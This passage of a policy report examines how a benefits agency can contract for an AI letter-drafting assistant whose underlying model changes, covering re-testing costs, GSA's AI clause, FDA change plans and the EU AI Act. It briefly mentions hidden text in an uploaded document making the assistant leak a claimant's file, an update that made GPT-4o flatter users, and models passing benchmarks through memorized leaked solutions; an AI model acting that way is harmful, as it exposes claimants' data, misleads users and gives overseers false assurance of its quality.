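Developers' promises do not rule out such drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which states that the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Facchini notes that the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter.

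A name that points to the latest version is even less stable. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed completely.

Evidence is mixed on whether models announced as new versions behave like their predecessors. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that models from one family resemble each other in what they refuse, even across generations. Between two generations of Llama, the rate of excessive refusals rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. That is a small change for a researcher comparing families, but a contract with a 7% limit would have required the agency to reject the newer model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. Similarities within a family may help the agency guess where a new model will fail,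 but the agency still needs to test it.

### How long a version stays in service

Most of the dates below come from Facchini. The GPT-5 date comes from a shutdown notice that a customer quotes in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Version | First offered | Withdrawn or redirected | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (dated version) | April 2025 | January 2027 (announced) | 21 months |
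| Mistral Large 2411 | November 2024 | May 2026 | About 18 months |
| GPT-5 (dated version) | August 2025 | December 2026 (announced) | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 on Together AI's shared service | August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks |

These examples are not a random sample, but other OpenAI versions fit the pattern. *Deprecation notice*, another forum post, lists models dated December 2024 to March 2025 that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in July 2026, 16 to 19 months after those dates. A company can also remove a model from its chat product before removing it from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

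If each version lasts 16 months and the integrator adopts it on the day of release, a three-year contract needs three versions, not seven. Re-testing would then take about 9,000 clean drafts instead of 21,000. The agency could save a lot of reading by asking the integrator to skip optional upgrades, but it would wait longer for improvements, and each replacement might differ more from the last.

### Why a test named in the contract ages

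A contract may name a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. A benchmark is saturated when most new models score near the maximum. It then no longer helps a buyer choose between bids, but it can still show that a model has become worse.

Faulty answers and leaked problems are more damaging. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was once a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. If a contract had required a score of 90%, a model would have had to pass some of the faulty tests, which it could do, for example, by reproducing memorized solutions.

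The agency's private files can become less reliable as a test over time in the same ways. When the legislature changes the income limit, some recorded answers become wrong. The integrator learns which files cause errors, and a hosted model's developer receives the text of every test file. The contract is safer if it specifies a procedure for creating each new test: "Before a new model enters service, the agency shall draw 3,000 files at random from cases closed in the last three months. Two officers shall agree on the correct decision in each before they see a draft."

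Fresh files make scores harder to compare over time because one batch may be more difficult than another. The agency can solve this by also running the outgoing model on the new files.

### Full re-tests, fixed subsets and live monitoring

The table compares four ways to check the assistant after acceptance, again assuming five minutes to read a draft.

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
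| Full re-test on 3,000 drafts | 250 hours per model | Kinds of file that the sample lacks, and changes after the test |
| Fixed subset of 300 drafts | 25 hours per model | Error rates below about 1 in 100, and new kinds of error |
| Reading 200 live letters a month | 17 hours a month | Rare errors, and harm before anyone finds the pattern |
| Automatic change detection | Often under a dollar a year per endpoint | What changed, and whether it matters |

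Only a full re-test can support a claim that the system meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. It suits a new model, but the agency can't repeat it for every edit to the system prompt.

A fixed subset is useful for those smaller changes, especially if it includes the files that earlier models got wrong. But a new model may fail in ways the subset doesn't test. In Facchini's experiment, DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders, while its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who repeated only that check would have reported an improvement, even though the gap between how often the model funded founders from elite universities and how often it funded others had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

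The agency can reduce the work of a full re-test by having a program compare the decisions in the old and new models' drafts. If the decisions differ in 3% of 3,000 files, officers need to read 90 pairs of drafts. The agency should first run the old model twice, because the same model can reach different decisions on the same file. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, that happened 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. The comparison misses errors that both models make and harmful changes in wording that leave the decision the same.

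Live monitoring covers real claimants, including kinds missing from the test, but it is slow to detect a change. If the error rate rises from 1 to 5 in 1,000, about 21 of the roughly 4,200 letters the agency sends each month will contain a wrong refusal, assuming caseworkers miss them all. A monthly sample of 200 letters has only a 63% chance of including at least one. Finding one wouldn't prove that the rate had risen, since 18% of samples would include at least one at the old rate.

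Automatic detection is much faster and very cheap. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the letter "x" would cost $0.14 a year. That method requires an endpoint that reveals its probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, did so. The 2026 method requires only the model's replies. It relies on finding inputs for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of them clearly more likely. Hourly checks cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. An alert should lead to a re-test on the fixed subset before anyone judges the model.

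*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards for safety and performance. These gates work when the integrator chooses to move to a new version. They can't stop a change the provider makes under the same name, so the agency also needs monitoring.

Re-testing at fixed intervals is a poor substitute for re-testing after each change. Facchini describes New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, under which a bias audit is valid for up to a year, and argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits instead. If the benefits agency tested only at the start of each year, it would test three of its seven models.

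The agency needs a record of the exact model version behind every letter to know when a test result has expired, and Facchini also recommends keeping one. That record isn't enough by itself, so the integrator should also check the provider's announcements. When Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, it disclosed the change in a changelog and not in the model's responses.

Other signs come from the casework. A sudden rise in the share of drafts that refuse a claim may mean that the model has changed, and a rise in self-employed claimants means that the old sample no longer represents the claimants. More corrections by caseworkers are a bad sign, but fewer corrections may mean either that the drafts have improved or that the caseworkers have stopped reading them closely. The agency can check whether they are reading closely by adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue,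 counting how many the caseworkers catch, and removing the rest before anyone sends them.

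## Setting terms for changes to the model

A re-test protects claimants only if the agency finishes it before the new model drafts real letters. The agency therefore needs early notice of the change, access to the new model, and continued use of the old one until the re-test is done. An integrator doesn't have to provide any of these unless the contract requires it.

### What each term buys and what it costs

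Version pinning is the simplest term to ask for. A clause might read: "The integrator shall serve version 4.2 of the model, with the same system prompt, filters and settings, until 30 June 2028." The clause names the filters and settings because a developer can change them without changing the weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An integrator with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep this promise, but one that rents a hosted model probably can't, since none of the versions in the last section's table stayed in service for two years. An integrator that rents can make the weaker promise to switch only when the developer withdraws the old version.

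The weaker promise is still worth money. Suppose that testing a new model takes 500 hours and that an officer's time costs $50 an hour, an invented figure. Testing six replacements would cost the agency $150,000. If the integrator switched only when it had to, and did so twice in three years, testing would cost $50,000. The promise would therefore be worth up to $100,000 to the agency, minus whatever it loses by using an older model. That loss may be considerable, because an old version keeps its known faults and attackers have longer to study it.

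The integrator can easily give advance notice of a change it chooses to make, since it only has to wait a month before using a better model. Notice of a change the developer decides on is harder to promise, because the integrator needs a supply agreement with a matching notice period. A developer with thousands of customers may not negotiate one for a single benefits agency.

The agency also cannot test the successor from notice alone, so it needs access to the successor while the old model is still running. It can then compare the two models' decisions on the same files. The integrator has to connect and secure a second model for a few weeks, and security rules may restrict the test. MeriTalk reports that the new clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA) generally requires contractors to keep government data on agreed premises or in services accredited under FedRAMP, the US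 government's security programme for cloud services. If the successor runs on a service without that accreditation, it cannot receive real claimants' files, even for a test, unless the contracting officer consents in writing. The agency could use invented files instead, but they would be less realistic.

A duty to re-test makes the switch to a new model depend on the test result: "No new model shall draft a letter to a claimant until the agency has confirmed in writing that it passed the test." Deciding who pays is awkward. If the agency pays for every test, the integrator has no reason to limit the number of changes, but if the integrator pays, it may skip upgrades that would have helped claimants. As a compromise, the integrator could pay when it chose the change and split the cost with the agency when the developer forced it.

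A veto lets the agency refuse even a model that passed the test, for instance because caseworkers find its tone cold. The integrator may then have to maintain an old version for one customer after moving all the others to a new one, and it will charge for that risk. It may also expect the agency to withhold consent to get a discount. A veto works against upgrades that the integrator chooses, but it does much less when the developer withdraws a model, because refusing the successor doesn't keep the old version in service. An agency that wants a usable veto needs a fallback, such as a second model that has already passed the test or enough caseworkers to write the letters themselves.

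All these terms slow down urgent repairs. If hidden text in an uploaded document can make the assistant reveal someone's file, the fix should not wait 30 days, so the contract needs an exception for urgent changes. The exception has to be narrow, because an integrator that is late with its notice will be tempted to call any change urgent. It could read: "The integrator may make a change at once if delay would expose claimants' data. It shall tell the agency the same day and keep the previous version ready for use, and the agency may test the change afterwards as if it were new."

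### How GSA's clause developed

GSA published a first draft of terms of this kind on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It issued the final text on 28 September, which took effect on 19 October. All three versions are numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, from GSA's purchasing regulation.

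In the March draft, GSA asked contractors to use "reasonable effort" to give the government access to a successor model alongside the existing one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one before discontinuing or replacing the old model. GSA did not define "major" or "minor", and the developer's label is a poor guide to how much testing a change needs. Developers choose their own version numbers, and the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users kept the same product name.

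The same draft gave contractors seven days after identifying a change that materially increased bias or weakened safeguards to report it. They had to describe the change, its purpose, how they had evaluated it and any new limitations. They also had to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider or materially changing an existing one. These were default periods, which an ordering agency and its contractor could revise by agreement in each order.

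GSA also reserved the right to run its own automated tests at any time and to keep them secret, which stops a supplier from tuning a model to pass them. This right covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so GSA could test the model with its filters in place, but the wording seems to leave out a successor that has not been deployed yet. An agency that wanted to test the successor before the switch would have had to rely on the "reasonable effort" access. The March draft did not make the switch wait for a test result or let the agency veto it, although the agency could stop using the system.

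The June draft added a definition of material change and renamed the "change management" terms "Change Notification", according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The new name was more accurate, since most of the terms required contractors to report changes and few gave the government any control. Contractors would have had to give 30 days' written notice of changes such as swapping providers or reducing data protection controls, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The periods of access to a successor stayed at 30 and 15 days (PilieroMazza, 2026).

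The table compares the March draft with the final text, as The Legal 500 and the trade publication FedScoop describe it.

| Event or duty | March draft | Text in force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change of model or provider | 30 days' notice before a material change to the disclosed AI systems or to a provider | 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a model |
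| Developer withdraws a version | Reasonable effort to give 30 or 15 days' access to the successor | Notice within 5 business days of the developer's own; best efforts to give access to the successor |
| Change weakens safeguards or accuracy | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | Notice within 7 days |
| Emergency change | No special rule | A separate rule |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model for accuracy |

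The notice of deprecation is the most useful addition, because it covers a decision that the integrator doesn't make. Its value depends on how much notice the developer gives, since losing a week matters little with six months' notice but could leave the agency only one week out of two. Lawyers usually read "best efforts" as a heavier promise than "reasonable efforts", but American courts have not separated the two consistently. An agency that needs a fixed period for evaluation would do better to specify its length in its own order.

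FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the trigger for the seven-day duty as a "material change that materially increases" output bias, and the duty also covers weaker safeguards and worse performance or truthfulness. The integrator must therefore judge both whether a change is material and whether its effect is material before it owes any notice. If the share of drafts that refuse a claim rose from 30% to 33%, the integrator could honestly call that immaterial, though it would mean 1,500 more refusals a year among the agency's 50,000 letters. A definition based on events leaves less room for argument: "Any change to the model version, its host, the filters or the system prompt is material." This will also cover some trivial edits, so the agency should require a shorter test for small changes and keep the full test for a new model.

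An agency that signed its contract before the clause existed may have to give the contractor something in return for adding it. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may add new GSA terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration". In contract law, consideration is something of value given in return for a promise. During a competition, the agency can get the same promise as part of the bid.

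### From "unbiased AI principles" to reasonable efforts

One duty in the clause applies to every model, changed or not, and GSA rewrote that duty almost completely. The March version required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that an AI system was truthful, acknowledged uncertainty and was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The system was not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

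The June draft dropped the reference to diversity but still set out the principles at length, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The draft also barred contractors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

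In the final text, contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions and to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and told FedScoop that it reflected how unworkable the old requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA could not drop the subject, because an executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles.

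A duty of effort is easier to carry over from one model to the next. Nobody can promise that a version that does not exist yet will be neutral on every question, but a contractor can keep records of how it chose and configured each new model. But the duty guarantees little about results. The benefits agency's integrator neither designs nor trains the model, so its "reasonable efforts" mostly means choosing a suitable model and writing a careful system prompt. If the next version wrongly refuses twice as many claimants, the integrator may still have complied, so the agency still needs its own limit on wrong refusals.

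The drafting is also a little careless. The same sentence that requires reasonable efforts also provides that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete. Read literally, this is an absolute duty, and it falls on the contractor instead of the model. GSA presumably meant that the model should acknowledge uncertainty and that the contractor need only make reasonable efforts to ensure it does, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

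Critics still object to parts of the final clause. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that contractors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may also still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports tests for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version much less harmful, but thought an administration with a political agenda could still read the accuracy duty broadly. The vagueness is a bigger problem when the model changes often, because the integrator has to guess whether each new version will pass an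 undefined test.

### Promising what the developer has not disclosed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the objectors, and their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The most important complaint about the change terms was that integrators cannot report what developers do not tell them. The March draft made the contractor responsible for any service provider's compliance, even if the two had no contract. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned contractors that they might have "no realistic mechanism to compel" a provider. After the June draft, BSA, a software trade association, argued that providers of language model services were unlikely to be able to comply.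 It asked GSA to exempt them unless they build and run custom systems for the government. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted a risk-based standard to replace what it saw as absolute language on material changes, and time for contractors to fix a breach.

The complaint is fair for changes that nobody announces. When researchers found 37 suspected changes in hosted models in 2025, no provider confirmed any of them. An integrator couldn't give 30 days' notice of such a change, even if the contract penalised it for failing to.

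This argument is much less convincing for other changes. The integrator chooses the developer and can compare how much warning different developers give, which the agency is badly placed to do. The integrator can also run an automatic check for unannounced changes, often for less than a dollar a year. A buyer can reasonably insist on prompt notice of any change that the integrator knows about or that a check named in the contract would have revealed. The integrator would then bear the consequences of choosing a secretive developer, but would not have to predict future changes.

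GSA's final text partly does this. The deadline for a deprecation notice runs from the developer's announcement, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a material violation runs from the contractor's actual knowledge of it. GSA also dropped the June draft's four supplier roles, each of which had its own companion clause. Contractors now pass requirements down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that they handle government data. Nvidia had argued during the summer that duties should depend on who handles the data, regardless of who made the model.

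GSA's data test gives a sensible result for the benefits agency. If the developer hosts the model, its computers receive every claimant's file, so the terms have to cover the developer. If the integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer receives none of the files, so the test should leave it out. That answers much, but not all, of the objection from PSC, the contractors' trade body, that terms could not flow down to open-weight developers. GSA lets contractors leave out the foreign-control requirements for models whose code, training data and weights are all published, but FedScoop notes that there is no such exception for models with only their weights published.

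A requirement to pass terms down only obliges the integrator to ask the developer for them. If the developer refuses, the integrator must find another developer or give up the contract. The Legal 500 notes that an integrator may still depend on its provider for information about system changes, and advises contractors to update their supply agreements.

Mondaq also expects the argument over commercial terms to continue, because the clause still overrides contractors' own agreements when the two conflict. Suppose the developer's standard terms let it change the model without notice, and the integrator passes those terms on to the agency. The clause would prevail between the agency and the integrator, but it would not require the developer to give notice. The integrator would owe the agency 30 days' notice without having received any from the developer.

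The final text mentions the four supply-chain roles that GSA had stopped defining, and according to Mondaq, it is unclear whether GSA will issue new companion clauses for them. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, sees many improvements but told FedScoop that several areas could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government.

### Fitting 3,000 cases into 30 days

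Suppose the benefits agency buys through GSA, and its integrator gives exactly 30 days' notice of a new model. As the last section explained, supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean drafts. That section allowed five minutes to read each draft, but with fresh files an officer must also check that the recorded decision was right, so ten minutes is more realistic. At that rate, the review takes 500 hours.

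Three officers, each working 40 hours a week, would need 29 days. That leaves one day, which isn't enough to connect the new model, run the files, discuss doubtful cases and decide. Four officers would finish in 22 days and leave just over a week for everything else.

The next table sets aside one week for that other work and shows how many full-time reviewers the agency needs.

| What the agency gets | Days left for reading | Reviewers needed |
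|---|---|---|
| 60 days with both models | 53 | 2 |
| 30 days with both models | 23 | 4 |
| 15 days with both models, as in the March draft for a minor version | 8 | 11 |
| 21 days from the developer, passed on by the integrator a week later | 7 | 13 |

Few agencies can take 11 experienced officers off casework at short notice. With 15 days, an agency would have to either test a smaller sample and accept a weaker conclusion about the error rate, or start using the model before the review was complete.

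These figures assume that the agency can use the new model from the first day. If the integrator sends a notice on day one but opens access on day ten, the agency has only 20 days. After setting aside the week for other work, it needs seven reviewers instead of four. The contract can prevent this by stating, "The 30 days shall run from the day on which the agency can run its own files on the new model."

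Thirty days is also too short to repeat a failed test, and even a good model will often fail a test that allows no errors. After a failure, the integrator needs perhaps a week to look for a cause, and the agency needs another 22 days to review a fresh sample. With the first review and the week for setting up, the total is about 58 days. A good model would fail the longer test of 6,300 drafts less often, because it allows two errors, but that test takes 1,050 hours and would need eight reviewers to fit into the 30 days.

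Having a second officer check the decision in every file would raise the work from 500 hours to 750 and the number of reviewers from four to six. An agency should therefore design its test before it agrees on a notice period. If it accepts GSA's 30 days first, it may find that it cannot finish the test in time when the model is first replaced.

### When the notice comes after the change

The seven-day duty lets an integrator give notice after a change, since integrators can't always know in advance that a change will weaken a model. The benefits agency sends about 200 letters each working day. Suppose the developer alters a filter without changing the model's name, and the rate of wrong refusals rises from 1 to 5 in 1,000. Three weeks later, the integrator works out what happened from caseworkers' complaints, and it tells the agency a week after that.

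By then the agency has sent 4,000 letters. If caseworkers catch no errors, about 20 of those letters contain a wrong refusal, compared with four at the old rate. The integrator has met a deadline of seven days from identifying the change. If the agency keeps using the assistant during a 30-day re-test, it will send about 4,200 more letters, including another 21 with wrong refusals.

The agency also has to find the people it has already harmed. The model's name stayed the same, so the agency's version records don't show when the model changed. The agency must estimate the date and recheck every refusal since then. If 30% of letters refuse a claim, it must recheck 1,200 files, which would take 200 hours. Some of the 20 claimants may have missed the deadline to appeal by then.

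The integrator cannot report a change it hasn't noticed, so it may be unable to meet a deadline of seven days from the change itself. If it could, the deadline would help, because the agency would learn of the change after 1,000 letters and about five wrong refusals. Counting from the day the integrator identifies the change, as the March draft did, favours an integrator that never looks. The contract should therefore require the integrator to check for changes as well as report them: "The integrator shall check the hosted model for changes every hour and shall report any alert to the agency within one working day."

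This clause requires notice of an alert before anyone knows whether the change matters. A quick test cannot reliably settle whether it does. If the error rate has risen to 5 in 1,000, a typical subset of 300 drafts has a 78% chance of containing at least one wrong refusal, compared with 26% at the old rate. Many alerts will turn out to be harmless, so the agency needs a response that is practical to repeat. It could have a second caseworker check only the refusals until the full review is complete, while letters that grant a benefit go out as usual. At ten minutes each, checking 60 refusals a day would take ten hours.

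## Approving a range of changes in advance

Notice gives the benefits agency time to examine a new model, but the parties still have to agree on what results would be good enough. If they leave this until the old model is about to be withdrawn, the integrator has most of the bargaining power. They can agree before signing by writing a predetermined change plan, which lists the changes the integrator may make and the tests each change must pass. A change that fits the plan and passes its tests goes ahead without a new negotiation, and any other change needs a new decision by the agency.

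Approving a range of changes in advance is the best answer to the objection that nobody can specify a system that keeps changing. The agency only has to specify how well the model that drafts letters in the third year must perform, not describe the model itself. Maskin and Tirole's contracts work in a similar way, by fixing what an unforeseen event is worth to the parties and leaving the physical details until later. The most developed version comes from US medical device regulation.

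### The three parts of a medical change plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices, including software that uses AI, before anyone may sell them. A maker generally has to apply again for a later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets FDA approve a plan for changes together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps them.

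The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, a maker might plan to retrain the model on more data from the same kind of patient or to support another brand of scanner. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every customer will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

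The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The maker keeps its test data separate from its training data and fixes the pass marks in advance. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. The agency could use the same rule to stop an integrator from repeatedly adjusting the system prompt until the model passes.

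FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If the agency's plan allowed each new model to make up to a fifth more errors than its predecessor, the error rate after six replacements could be nearly three times the first model's, even though every model had passed. Similarly, when a maker seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one, Congress requires it to compare the new device with the version of the older one that FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under a plan.

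The last part is the impact assessment, in which the maker explains the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests control those risks. The assessment must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a retrained model and a new camera might each work well with the old equipment but badly together.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the limits of approving changes in advance. In one example, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The maker needs to submit a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

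Another device analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its maker may extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum standard in the plan. The maker is not allowed to add a heat-sensitive camera, which the plan doesn't mention, or to offer a version directly to patients, which would bring new risks.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker tests it. The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the set of answers that testers treat as correct) from the one in the protocol. FDA would require a new application here too. An integrator might be in the same position if it could no longer get experienced benefits officers to read the drafts and used trainees instead.

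A maker that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seek to seize the device or stop its sale. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that most changes to the plan itself also need a new application. A buyer lacks a regulator's powers, so its contract must specify what happens when the integrator departs from the plan or wants to change it.

### How makers have used the plans

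Fibresolve is an authorised device, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without an invasive procedure. Its maker has used the device's plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of other patients it correctly rules out. It also had to do no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

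Fibresolve is an easier case than the letter assistant because it has one main task and its maker controls the retraining, but the agency could still copy the subgroup comparison.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a change plan, including 15 in radiology and four in neurology. FDA published its final guidance on these plans only that December, so the share may have risen since. The count doesn't show how many makers used their plans, or whether patients were as safe as they would have been if FDA had reviewed each change.

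### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider (usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

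Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) points to a possible contradiction between the two articles, because a change that the provider planned might still affect compliance. The contradiction looks smaller because the definition is itself about unplanned changes. It is harder to say whether the exception would help an integrator whose developer replaces the model. The letter assistant does not learn from the agency's letters, so the integrator would probably have to rely on the general definition and show that it had planned the replacement. The sentence "The model may change" would be weak evidence of such planning, since the Act requires the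 technical documentation to describe predetermined changes in detail.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields, which include decisions about eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. If a European agency signed a three-year contract for the letter assistant in autumn 2026, the first requirements would take effect with nearly two years left on the contract.

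### The EU's model clauses

The Public Buyers Community, which the European Commission supports, publishes model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. One version is for high-risk systems, and a "light" version is for other systems that may still harm people. A comparison on the Oregon State Bar's technology law site explains how each version treats changes.

Under the high-risk version, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment before delivery and a new one after any substantial modification. In each assessment, the supplier verifies its quality system, examines the technical documentation, and checks that the design and development are consistent with that documentation. The clauses make this public-law duty a contractual one, which the buyer can enforce before the Act's deadlines.

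The light version defines substantial modification more simply and has no conformity assessment. After such a modification the supplier must update its documentation, but a buyer that wants a particular re-test should add it to the contract. With either version, the buyer should attach a list of the changes it regards as planned and the test for each. Otherwise, the parties may disagree about whether a new model was part of the original plan.

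The clauses are voluntary, and their drafters intended them for use until the AI Act fully applies. The postponement means they will stay useful for longer.

### Why general-purpose models fit the method less well

A medical change plan works best when the maker changes a few known things, but a new language model may change many things at once. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model on which firms build their own products, may affect a device's refusals, content rules and output format. The agency cannot list the next model's improvements in a plan because the developer may not have trained that model yet.

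The integrator would also struggle to write the protocol that FDA recommends, because it can't describe the training data or justify changes to the model's structure unless the developer discloses them. The integrator can still explain how it will choose test files, measure errors and introduce the new version.

FDA is considering how to deal with this. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a non-binding discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that FDA might assess such a device much as medicine assesses a doctor, first testing many abilities and then checking performance in realistic settings. After a change, the maker could test the same abilities again, possibly under a change plan. The tests would cover the device as users receive it, not the foundation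 model alone. FDA also asks how makers should handle changes the model's developer makes.

Testing abilities suits the agency better than listing changes, because it doesn't require anyone to know what happened inside the model. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal scores could behave very differently on unfamiliar data. A fixed set of tests also covers only the abilities that somebody chose to test. The maker of the patient monitor noticed one unexpected ability and could decide whether to offer it, but a language model may start using a new ability without anyone asking, for instance by adding debt advice to a letter about benefits.

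Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, agrees that change plans could help but finds that FDA's paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary so much, even though makers should derive their pass marks from those requirements. The agency has the same difficulty with the advice in its letters.

Automatic graders also complicate advance approval. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating language models that judge other models' output. If an integrator picks a new model because an automatic grader prefers it, approval by the same grader adds little evidence. The paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of changes chosen this way, but acknowledges that the feasibility of its proposals needs testing. The agency could assign the test drafts to officers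 who took no part in choosing the model.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) is more ambitious and treats change plans as the key to regulating medical AI agents that modify themselves. That seems a lot to expect from a method that depends on a short list of specific changes, each with its own test.

There is also little experience with language models to learn from. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to device makers, disagrees and points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath. The agency's requirement that ordinary program code apply the income test would have a similar effect, leaving the plan less to control.

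Developers could make plans easier to write by disclosing more. FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer would describe its model, the model's known failures and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. A central purchasing body could keep similar files for public agencies. FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", but a developer has more reason to cooperate when it wants to sell to hundreds of agencies than when a single integrator asks.

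### A change plan for the letter assistant

The benefits agency could attach a plan like this to its contract:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The integrator may replace the model with a later version from the same developer and adjust the system prompt to suit it. The host, the tools, the kinds of input and the topics of the letters shall stay the same. |
| Error test | The agency shall draw 3,150 files at random from cases closed in the last three months. The new model passes if it makes no more than two wrong refusals. |
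| Comparison | The agency shall compare the new model's decisions with the outgoing model's on the same files, and with the first model's on the acceptance-test files. Where they differ, the new model must be right at least as often as the old one. |
| New topics | Officers shall record any topic that the agency's list of letter contents does not include. If such a topic appears in more than 30 drafts, the change falls outside the plan. |
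| Impact assessment | Before the test, the integrator shall state in writing what the new model may do worse, how it may interact with earlier changes, and which check would reveal a problem. |
| Failure | A model that fails shall not enter service under this plan. The agency shall repeat the test, on new files, only if the cause lay in the test itself. |
| Other changes | Any other change needs the agency's written consent. |

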